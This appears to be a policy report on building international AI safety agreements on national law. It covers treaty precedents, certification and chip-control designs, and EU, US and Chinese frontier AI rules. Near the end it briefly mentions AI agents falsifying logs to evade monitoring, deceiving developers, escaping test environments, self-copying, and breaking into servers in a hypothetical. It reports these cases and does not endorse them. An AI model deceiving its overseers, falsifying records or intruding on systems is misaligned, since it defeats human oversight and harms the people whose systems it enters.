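| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Not applicable to companies; it banned government weapons | 93–5 in 1988 | Left 2019 |

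### Ozone

The ozone agreements are the best case for starting with national law. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in spray cans and refrigerators, destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to regulate such chemicals in 1977, and federal agencies banned most CFC aerosols the next year. In 1984 an environmental group sued the EPA for not restricting CFCs further. American producers therefore risked facing stricter rules than their foreign competitors. DuPont, the largest producer, announced its support for international limits in 1986, a year before governments adopted the Montreal Protocol.

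The 1978 ban covered much less than the protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s. Congress passed a broader law in 1990, around the time the parties agreed to end CFC production. National law and the international agreement thus became stricter in turn.

Low cost explains at least as much of the Montreal Protocol's success as domestic law does. Companies found substitutes for CFCs, and American officials expected the benefits, mainly fewer skin cancers, to be many times the costs. Most other countries joined before they had much or any CFC law of their own, and they stayed too. The protocol restricted trade with countries outside it, and from 1990 a fund paid developing countries' compliance costs.

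The Kigali Amendment is better evidence that prior law helps. It requires countries to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but turned out to warm the climate. In December 2020, before the Senate had considered the amendment, Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act as part of a large spending bill, requiring an 85 percent cut in American HFC production and consumption by 2036. Twenty-one Republicans voted for Kigali when it reached the Senate in 2022. By then, companies had to make the cuts whether or not the United States joined, so rejecting the amendment would have saved them little. Joining would protect their access to foreign markets, because the amendment restricts trade with non-members from 2033.

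The Senate's vote for the Kigali Amendment shows that a domestic statute can make treaty approval easier. It is much weaker evidence about durability, since Kigali has bound the United States for less than four years. The statute passed partly because American manufacturers already sold substitutes for HFCs and wanted a larger market for them. Cheap substitutes could therefore explain both the statute and the Senate vote.

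### Climate

Carbon dioxide was far more expensive to control, and the United States had no national limit on it when the Kyoto talks began. In July 1997 the Senate resolved unanimously that the country should not sign a climate agreement that spared developing countries from new commitments or seriously harmed the American economy. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted that December, set binding targets only for industrialised countries. President Bill Clinton did not submit it to the Senate, which therefore never voted on it, although Taylor writes that the Senate rejected it. President George W. Bush abandoned the protocol in 2001. A national limit would have helped Kyoto's chances, but the expected cost and the exemption for China and India also explain why Congress had not passed one.

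Canada left the Kyoto Protocol despite having both legislative consent and a statute behind it. Its House of Commons backed ratification by 195 votes to 77 in 2002. In 2007 the opposition parties passed an act requiring the government to plan for meeting its Kyoto target, over the objections of Prime Minister Stephen Harper's minority government. The government's plans fell short, and a federal court declined to enforce the act. Harper won a majority in 2011, which gave his government the votes to repeal the act. That December the government gave notice of withdrawal from Kyoto, saying compliance would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars, and Parliament repealed the act six months later.

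President Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement without going through Congress. According to Taylor, Obama's negotiators kept out any significant binding commitment that would arguably have needed Senate approval, so countries set their own emissions targets. The main measure for meeting the American target was the Clean Power Plan, an agency rule for power stations. The Supreme Court suspended the rule in February 2016, seven months before Obama joined the agreement.

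President Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that he would withdraw the United States from the Paris Agreement. The agreement's terms delayed him, because no country could give notice during its first three years and notice took another year to take effect. He gave notice on 4 November 2019, and President Joe Biden moved to rejoin on his first day in office, as *Biden Administration Reengages with International Institutions and Agreements* (2021) recounts. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

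The second US exit from the Paris Agreement partly tests whether national law helps, because by then the United States had a major climate statute. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 paid companies and households to adopt clean energy, but it did not require the country to meet its Paris target. It passed the Senate 51–50 with no Republican votes, and it did not stop Trump from leaving the agreement. In July 2025, Republicans cut short many of its subsidies in another law that passed the Senate 51–50. The statute still took longer to undo than the agreement, because Trump could order withdrawal in a day, while cutting the subsidies required a vote of Congress, which kept some of them. The party in power therefore predicts US membership in the Paris Agreement much better than the presence of a climate law does.

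### Iran

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal was a political commitment that Congress never approved, and Trump left it in May 2018. Both the lack of congressional approval and existing American law made it easier for a president to leave. Congress had passed a series of sanctions laws since 2009, and Obama gave Iran relief by using his power to waive them. Each waiver lasted only a few months, so a president could end American participation by not renewing them.

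Congress's review law didn't give the deal domestic backing either. Taylor, who helped negotiate the law, says committee staff designed a vote that could stop the deal only if at least sixty senators opposed it. Democrats could accept this because it left the outcome uncertain, and she thinks Republican leaders saw some advantage in making Democrats from competitive states vote on the deal. That September, all 54 Republicans and four Democrats voted to advance a resolution against the deal, two short of the number needed, so it survived with the support of only a minority of senators.

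The review law also required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying. Trump refused to do so in October 2017, seven months before he left the deal, though international inspectors were reporting that Iran had kept to the limits.

If Congress had repealed its sanctions on Iran in 2015, Trump would have had a harder time restoring them after leaving the nuclear deal, although presidents can impose many sanctions under emergency powers. But a majority of Congress opposed the deal, so it was never going to pass such a repeal. Partisanship explains both why there was no such law and why the US withdrew. Withdrawing also cost American companies little, because other US sanctions still kept most of them out of Iran.

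### Treaties that presidents left

The Senate's consent to the ABM Treaty in 1972 mattered less than what lawmakers wanted almost thirty years later. The treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, and only two senators voted against it. But in 1999 Congress made it American policy to deploy a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. The Senate passed that bill 97–3, a stronger vote than many treaties get. President Bush wanted to build such a defence, so in December 2001 he gave the six months' notice required to withdraw from the treaty.

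The INF Treaty banned a whole class of land-based missiles. Trump withdrew in 2019, after the United States had accused Russia for five years of testing and then deploying a forbidden missile. Some of his officials also objected that the treaty did not restrict China. American law could not have prevented a Russian violation, and leaving after a partner cheats may be a form of enforcement that keeps other agreements credible. Both treaties limited what governments did with their own weapons, as the unwritten Shenzhen understanding on military AI would. They are weaker evidence about agreements whose duties fall on regulated companies.

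Trump also ended treaties on other subjects. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* includes the 1955 Treaty of Amity with Iran, which the Senate had approved, among the American exits announced since 2017. The Trump administration announced in October 2018 that it was terminating the treaty, less than five months after leaving the nuclear deal. The treaty had stayed in force for almost four decades after the two countries broke off diplomatic relations, which illustrates Swaine's warning about long-lived agreements. In January 2026 Trump announced that the United States would also leave the 1992 framework convention on climate change, which the Senate had also approved.

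US presidents can end treaties without Congress's approval because the Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one, as the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* explains. When President Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who has the power to end treaties.

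Congress has tried to close this gap for one treaty, with a December 2023 law that bars presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Lawmakers could attach the same condition to an AI agreement. Its value would depend on whether courts would enforce it against a president who claimed that the Constitution left the decision to him.

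## How would a treaty built on national AI regulation work?

Lawmakers can try to forbid a president from leaving an AI agreement, but negotiators can also write the agreement so that a country loses something by leaving. Several researchers have designed agreements in which companies report to a national regulator, the regulator inspects them and punishes violations, and an international body checks whether the regulator is doing its job.

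In the purest version, the international body certifies a country's system of regulation and leaves companies and models to that country's regulator. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) calls this jurisdictional certification.

### Following one training run

Suppose a company wants to train a model on 100,000 AI chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, and each chip performs about 400 trillion useful calculations a second. The run will take:

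100,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3 × 10^26 calculations

Researchers count these calculations in FLOP (floating-point operations). Lawmakers use the total as a rough guide to how capable, and therefore how dangerous, a model might be. There is no agreed threshold. Trager and colleagues give an illustrative figure of 10^24 FLOP, the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 and a 2023 US executive order used 10^26, as Scholefield, Martin and Barten note in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). The run in this example would cross those thresholds after about seven hours, three days and one month, so a regulator that wants to influence it must be told before it starts.

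Under the licensing rules that Trager and colleagues sketch, a company needs one licence for itself and another for its model. It tells the regulator in advance how it will train the model, on what data and with which hardware. The company or an outside evaluator assesses what harm the model could do.

The data centre needs its own licence if it has more than about 1,000 top-end chips. It may not rent computing power to an unlicensed company, and it must report any customer who trains a frontier model. The regulator therefore receives reports of the same training run from two businesses and can compare them. The two thresholds are also fairly consistent, since 1,000 of the chips in this example would need about a month to reach 10^24 FLOP.

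During training, the regulator checks that the run uses the declared hardware. Before release, it can require protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

The international body audits the country. Its auditors check whether the legislature has passed the required rules and whether the regulator has the staff and powers to enforce them. They might ask why the regulator approved a particular training run within a week, or why it has never refused one. If the country fails the audit, it loses its certificate, and every AI company there suffers, including those that obeyed the rules, so careful companies would have a reason to want a strict regulator.

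### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues' proposed body, the International AI Organization (IAIO), would write standards with national regulators and companies. Its board would include technical experts, civil society groups and governments from countries with and without frontier AI companies. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and reserves board seats for the ten countries that its outgoing board considers most advanced in nuclear technology. Reserved seats might persuade the leading AI states to join, but they would also give a large role in writing standards to the countries with the most to lose from strict ones.

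A few countries could start the IAIO and admit others later, according to *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* by Trager, Kreps and Harack. It wouldn't need a treaty. The International Organization for Standardization publishes thousands of industrial standards without one. Legislatures would still have a say, because the IAIO would have no penalties of its own and would rely on national trade laws.

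Those laws would restrict trade in two directions:

- **Imports.** Certified countries would refuse AI products from uncertified countries, as well as other goods whose makers used uncertified AI. A medical device could fall under the ban because its designers used a model trained in the wrong place.
- **Exports.** Certified countries would not sell advanced chips, and possibly AI models, to uncertified ones. A certificate would be necessary for buying chips but would not guarantee a sale, since governments also restrict chips for other reasons.

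World trade law has exceptions for safety and national security, and Trager and colleagues think these would cover both kinds of restriction. A government might still have to show that no milder measure would work. The import ban would also be hard to enforce, because a customs officer can't tell by inspecting a medical device which AI model helped design it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that governments would have to develop new ways to do it.

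*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) compares a basic and a strong version of the design. In the basic version, each certified country chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified ones. Restricting trade hurts the country that does it, so each government would prefer to leave it to others. In the strong version, a country must put the restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. The restrictions then apply automatically to any other member that loses its certificate, and governments that want to spare that member have to agree to change the rules.

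In the illustrative game earlier, states kept the deal only because each expected the other to respond to cheating. Under the strong version, a trade law already in force makes that response more believable than a promise to impose sanctions later. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and others, which found that treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. But they expect the strong version to be harder to launch, because before anyone has broken a rule, governments must accept the burden of punishing those who do.

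### Lessons from planes, ships and banks

Jurisdictional certification already exists in civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO can't ground planes, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country falls short of ICAO standards. China and the European Union have related rules. A government that wants its airlines to fly to the largest markets therefore has to regulate them properly.

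Shipping works in a similar way. The International Maritime Organization audits its members, and ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that neglect its standards.

An AI treaty could test results as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does for controls on money laundering. FATF's assessors examine whether a country's authorities achieve eleven outcomes, as well as whether the right laws exist. A country with an excellent AI law but only four people at its regulator would pass a purely legal review, but should fail an assessment like FATF's. FATF puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. Some governments have abused anti-money-laundering rules to harass their critics.

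The record of these bodies is encouraging but hard to interpret. Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of that improvement. Compliance with FATF's recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, but nobody can measure money laundering well enough to say how much it fell.

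Planes have to land and ships have to dock, so an inspector can hold them until the owner fixes any problems, but an AI model can cross a border as a download. The aviation approach therefore transfers better to chips, which someone has to transport, than to the software that runs on them.

### The military exclusion

Jurisdictional certification covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues exclude systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. They argue that private companies lead the field, that countries already know how to regulate civilian industries together, and that arms control is slow and often fails.

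National laws have similar gaps. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found exemptions for defence and national security across its sample. Governments often regulate those areas through unpublished documents, so outsiders can't tell whether any rules exist. If an intelligence agency took over the training run in the example, the run would no longer need a licence under the international standards. This is a danger to domestic politics as well as to safety.

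### Approval first, chips later

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a longer sequence. It starts with national law, adds an international agency and eventually makes access to chips depend on the agency's findings.

At first, companies in each country would notify their government before a frontier training run. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, such as a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually a regulator would have to approve the run in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. The regulator could also block the model's release if independent tests went badly.

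Belfield wrote this in September 2024 and based it on American rules that have partly disappeared. The first American step in the sequence was Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in 2023. It required companies to report very large training runs and share the results of safety tests. The order lasted less than fifteen months because the next president could cancel it alone, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, which was supposed to test models alongside foreign counterparts, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. American limits on chip exports survive in altered form.

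The next institution is an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, which would harmonise national rules and monitor whether countries follow them. Unlike the IAIO, it could look at individual companies and data centres, though Belfield regards the difference as a matter of degree. Monitoring would start with documents that companies have promised to publish. Inspectors could then check remotely by sending a puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers too slowly may be busy with an undeclared training run. Inspectors would learn that the chip was working but not what it was computing. Visits to data centres would come last; the IAEA needed more than a decade to settle its model agreement on inspections.

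The agency would gain force from a Secure Chips Agreement, which resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to countries that the agency had found non-compliant. Belfield gives several reasons to expect this to work:

- New chips are so much better than old ones that a country can't stay at the frontier by stockpiling.
- Many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.
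- The best AI chips are fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so the agreement would leave almost all of the trade alone.

Members would keep a register of chips and audit it at random. Suppose smugglers have diverted 10,000 of a million registered chips. An inspector who checks 300 at random will find at least one missing with a probability of:

1 - 0.99^300 ≈ 95 percent

A single missing chip could have an innocent explanation, but inspectors would then know where to look next. Random audits work well for catching someone who diverts chips for a frontier training run, because such a run needs so many, but they would be much worse at catching someone who diverted only fifty.

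Belfield also describes a fourth institution, a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies that would carry out the largest training runs itself. He considers it more legitimate and less open to misuse than a purely national project, but the least feasible option. The partnership would replace competing developers with a joint one, so it goes well beyond linking national regulators.

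### The power to pause

Scholefield and colleagues put more authority at the international level. Their Conditional AI Safety Treaty sets a threshold for computing power, above which auditors must examine the model and the developer's information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) would oversee the audits. If the network found the risks unacceptable, it could pause development.

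In the example, foreign institutes might help decide whether the run continues. A company obeys its own country's law, so an order to pause the run would need a national statute to authorize it. The institutes that existed in 2025 had mostly tested models with the developers' cooperation, which requires much less authority than ordering a developer to stop.

The network would also have to decide what counts as enough evidence. Testing is an immature science, and the UK's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. The review by Scholefield and colleagues contrasts two approaches. Luca Righetti thinks policymakers will need convincing proof of danger before they intervene, such as a controlled trial showing that a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argue that developers should have to provide evidence of safety. If tests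 were inconclusive, training would continue under the first approach and stop under the second. Because tests are often inconclusive, this choice would probably matter more than the exact computing threshold.

The most revealing tests require access to a model's weights and internal workings. Governments may allow only their own institute to run these tests, so other countries' institutes would have to accept its findings. China had no single official institute in early 2025, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

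### Safety in parallel

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks binding agreements with serious penalties are probably impossible between the two countries for now. Under his alternative, "AI safety in parallel", each government regulates AI because it considers this necessary for its own security, whatever the other does. Officials and researchers from both countries meet to share warnings and methods of testing for dangerous capabilities. The approach would benefit from a binding agreement but does not depend on one.

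Some safety methods also make models more capable, so the two sides would have to choose what to share. Sheehan says that if a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, the United States should probably want even an adversary to use it.

The talks would also show each side how well the other understands a risk. Chinese officials could claim to take it seriously without having done anything about it, but detailed questions about their tests would expose a bluff. Without talks, each country's leaders are likely to assume that the other country has abandoned safety to win the race.

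If the talks collapsed, each country's own rules would remain, so there would be little to withdraw from. But the approach does nothing to bring about safety measures that a country would take only if its rival took them too, such as a six-month delay in releasing a model. Sheehan acknowledges that safety in parallel may not be enough.

### The four designs compared

| | What must exist at home first | Who can say no | What a breach costs |
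|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues: jurisdictional certification | Licences for frontier models, their developers and large data centres; in the strong version, trade restrictions too | The regulator can refuse a licence; the IAIO can refuse a country's certificate | A company can lose its licence; a country can lose export markets and access to chips |
| Belfield: agency and chip agreement | Reporting of large training runs, later approval in advance | The regulator can refuse a run; chip-exporting members can refuse a sale | A company can lose access to chips; so can its whole country |
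| Scholefield and colleagues: Conditional AI Safety Treaty | A way to audit models above the threshold, and a law that gives a pause order force | The network of safety institutes | Development stops until the risks are acceptable |
| Sheehan: safety in parallel | Whatever each government decides it needs | Each government, within its own country | Nothing that the other country has agreed to impose |

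### When a regulator favours its own company

A government may be reluctant to stop a training run by its leading AI company, especially if a foreign rival is close behind. The regulator could approve weak safety plans while keeping its paperwork in order. Auditors who see only the regulator's files might not notice.

Aviation has had this problem even with a respected regulator. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, the European Union followed a day later, and the FAA held out for one more day. Other countries' freedom to refuse the plane was a better safeguard than the reputation of the American system.

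Foreign AI regulators could refuse a model in the same way, but they might have less evidence. Everyone could see that two planes had crashed, whereas a badly supervised training run might cause no visible harm for months.

Trager and colleagues suggest that leading states could run their own checks on other countries, as the FAA does, or make trade depend on direct inspection of companies. They warn that direct inspection would be controversial and could make the IAIO's certificate less valuable. It would also weaken one of the main advantages of their design, that national regulators keep foreign inspectors away from trade secrets. Countries are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology, so an AI company's home government would have reason to fear the same from AI inspections. Remote checks on chips would partly solve this problem because they can reveal an undeclared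 run without exposing the model, but they can't show whether a regulator has examined a declared run properly.

### A country too important to exclude

The threat of losing trade is strongest against countries that need foreign chips and customers. It is much weaker against the United States. American companies depend on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machinery, so US partners could in principle cut off the supply. But in considering whether allies could build frontier AI without the United States, Belfield doubts that East Asian governments would risk losing American military protection.

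The strong version of certification is particularly vulnerable to the exit of a key state. If the United States lost or gave up its certificate, every other member would have to stop importing American AI to keep its own. Some would probably choose American AI over their certificate. Each further departure would shrink the certified market and give the remaining members less reason to stay. Trager and colleagues recognise that one key state's exit could set off such a cascade and leave at best the basic version. The members' trade laws would slow this, but a legislature facing the loss of its country's main AI supplier might repeal them quickly.

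Threatening to withhold the most advanced chips would not influence China, because the United States already denies it them. Any influence has to come from offering to restore access. Belfield sees an advantage in the Secure Chips Agreement because it would give an excluded country a way to earn that access back. Even so, he expects an agency of US allies without China, because of general rivalry, Chinese anger at the export controls and fear of Chinese espionage.

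Sheehan rejects the exchange. He argues that a government can't make real progress on AI safety as a half-hearted concession, and that the United States should walk away if looser chip controls are all China wants. This seems right for research into dangerous capabilities, which depends on people looking hard for problems they may not want to find. It is less convincing for duties that inspectors can check, such as registering data centres, because a government could fulfil them even if it only wanted the chips.

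Certification therefore puts the most pressure on countries that want advanced AI but can't produce it alone. Belfield names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as large chip importers that had no effective rules for frontier AI when he wrote. For the two leading states, Belfield, like Trager and colleagues, relies much more on a shared interest in avoiding disaster.

### Countries outside the system

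A country that refuses to join could attract AI companies by promising not to regulate them. Belfield calls such a place a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. Chip-producing countries would have good reason not to supply it with chips, since the haven would undercut their own companies as well as their safety rules. A small state might also stay out because it can't afford a regulator. Trager and colleagues would let the IAIO inspect companies on that state's behalf, but the state would still impose any penalties itself.

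Chip controls are less useful once a model exists, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. A haven wouldn't need 100,000 chips if somebody there could steal a finished model or download a published one. Import bans wouldn't stop a criminal there from using the model to attack computers in a certified country.

Technical progress also makes it easier to stay outside the treaty. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of ability each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today could be matched with 10^24 FLOP less than seven years from now. A data centre with 1,000 of today's chips could then train it in about a month. Members could lower their thresholds in response, but they would have to license many more companies and track much smaller shipments of chips.

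## Is there enough national AI law to build on?

Most of the treaty designs above need a domestic regulator that can order an AI company to report, test or stop. As of December 2026, the European Union (EU) has such a regulator for frontier models. The United States has a few state laws and almost no binding federal rules. China has strong powers over AI services, but its binding rules mostly concern the content those services show the public.

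### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers any general-purpose model that a developer offers in Europe, wherever the developer is based. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" once its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

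Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own tests on a model and make the developer restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

The duties are less exact. Developers must report a serious incident "without undue delay", but the Act sets no deadline in days for general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice gives the companies that signed it two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports that the EU has since removed the Commission's power to extend such a code to everyone, and that no official technical standard for these models exists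 yet. Developers may also run the required tests without an outside evaluator.

### The United States

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, as Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI developers.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Every covered developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The office cannot inspect a data centre or test a model. The attorney general can sue large developers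 for up to $1 million per violation, whereas the EU could fine a developer with $10 billion in revenue up to $300 million. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours.

The Trump administration has tried for a year to override state AI laws. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge those laws in court, and he barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. A legislative proposal and a draft Federal Trade Commission statement followed. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute.

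Pressure can weaken or stop state AI laws even without a federal statute. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and the AI company xAI. In Utah, a bill on frontier AI with a 15-day reporting requirement cleared a House committee without dissent, then failed in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

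The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, uses California's threshold of 10^26. As introduced in July, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her Republican co-sponsor has not agreed to the changes.

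Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will be four votes short of the 60 needed to end a Senate filibuster, and much further from the two-thirds needed to override a veto. A federal frontier law before 2029 will therefore need some Republican votes and probably the president's signature.

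The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not provide national law that a treaty could build on. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September. It records their belief that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, but the companies firmly promise only to meet regularly about standards. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies argues that nobody could prove a breach of the "should" wording.

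Federal agencies test frontier models, but only if the developer agrees. An executive order of June 2026 encourages companies to give the government up to 30 days' access before release for classified tests of a model's hacking ability, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Washington has more power over exports, and has used export law to bar foreign nationals from using one of Anthropic's models.

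### China

China regulated generative AI in 2023, before the EU passed its AI Act. China still has no dedicated national AI law, as Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter* (2026) notes, so its AI rules are spread across regulations, technical standards and older laws on data and cybersecurity.

A company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public must first pass a security assessment and file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content. The technical standard for the assessment requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The questions cover 31 risks, such as calls to overthrow the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images and video. Rules on companion chatbots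 took effect in July 2026 and deal with emotional dependence and the protection of minors.

These rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally. The assessment also doesn't test whether a model could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. The second version of an official AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covers loss of control and chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. But the framework is guidance, so companies have no legal duty to test for these dangers.

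An October 2026 proposal from two Chinese ministries comes closer to frontier regulation. It would require licences to export the technology behind frontier models. As Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, a model would qualify if it had at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10^26 FLOP to train or ranked in the top ten on a recognised leaderboard. The draft would ban exports of AI that is especially good at hacking, escaping from test environments or copying itself. Companies must already register planned exports of the listed technologies, which will give the state better information about its own industry, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). However, these rules would not require a company to get a licence to build such a model or use it inside China.

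### What the regimes have in common

| | European Union | California | US federal government | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers offering general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Developers that train a model above 10^26 FLOP | Companies that volunteer | Companies offering generative AI to the public; exporters of listed technology |
| What they must report | Models above the threshold; serious incidents | Critical safety incidents; large developers also report on risks from internal use | Nothing under the June order or the Accord | Models before public launch; illegal content; planned exports |
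| Who inspects | The AI Office | Nobody; an emergency office receives reports | Security agencies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, if the company agrees | The CAC and other ministries |
| Penalty | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation | None | Warnings, suspension of the service, fines under other laws |
| Does it apply to the state's own AI? | To civilian bodies that offer a model; never to military or national security AI | No | No | Only to services offered to the public |

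The most useful common feature is a threshold based on the computing power used in training. The 3 × 10^26 FLOP training run described earlier would put its developer above the thresholds in EU and California law, the FRONTIER Act and China's draft. A treaty could therefore begin with governments telling each other which companies have trained models above 10^26 FLOP. The consequences would still differ, because passing that threshold triggers safety duties in California and an export licence requirement in China.

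The EU and California require incident reports and expect large developers to explain how they manage severe risks. A treaty could link those duties now, if the United States signed it and California cooperated. Government testers could also compare methods, although only the EU requires tests for the most dangerous capabilities. None of these regimes would provide a basis for a treaty on military AI.

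### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most potential members of a treaty have no company that trains frontier models. The August 2026 mapping covers nineteen of them, including Britain, India, Japan, Brazil and Kenya, and adds the EU as a twentieth jurisdiction. Five researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills between 8 June and 30 July. They looked for rules in four areas:

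- assessment of risks to a whole sector or society
- evaluation of models and checks on developers' claims
- prohibitions, and ways to detect breaches of them
- reporting of serious incidents

They worked from full legal texts and recorded when a completed search found nothing, so their results distinguish countries without a rule from countries nobody had examined.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Six of the 136 provisions on evaluation are binding, and two of those, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's, apply to the company that built the model. The paper's abstract counts only the EU's. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

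Rules on incident reporting are weaker still. The researchers found 27 provisions, and half of the jurisdictions have none of their own. Only three set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two of these are European, and the third applies to AI in Brazilian courts. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions had a binding rule in force that required AI developers to report serious incidents.

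These figures describe legal texts, not what companies do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", so a non-binding rule there may have more effect than its legal status suggests. The researchers based their categories partly on EU law, which helps explain why the EU scores best. They also chose the sample deliberately, so it does not represent the rest of the world.

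A treaty that only linked existing duties on developers would have little to link in these countries. They could still contribute incident reports from victims. India's cyber agency, for example, wants organisations to report AI-assisted hacking within six hours. But many countries rely on rules written for data breaches or financial crime, and a dangerous AI incident might involve neither.

### Testing the US-China incident channel

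The new channel for AI incidents needs much less national law than a licensing treaty. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that make major AI companies report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thinks a likely trigger for notification is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country.

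Suppose an agent from a Californian developer breaks into a Chinese delivery company's servers and copies customer records without hurting anyone. Under California's law, most critical safety incidents involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The main exception is when a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in might therefore count if the agent falsified its logs, as OpenAI's agents reportedly tried to do during the Hugging Face attack, but probably not if it left them accurate.

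Even if the break-in qualified, the developer would have 15 days to report it. California's emergency office could then pass the report to the federal government but would not have to. The Chinese government might learn of the break-in from the delivery company long before it heard from the US government.

Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent accidentally shuts down an American hospital's computers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm of this kind. Chinese cybersecurity rules require companies to report serious incidents on their own networks within hours, but they do not clearly cover damage that a company's model does to someone else's network abroad. The CAC's rules for AI services concern illegal content, so they do not clearly require the company to report the shutdown either.

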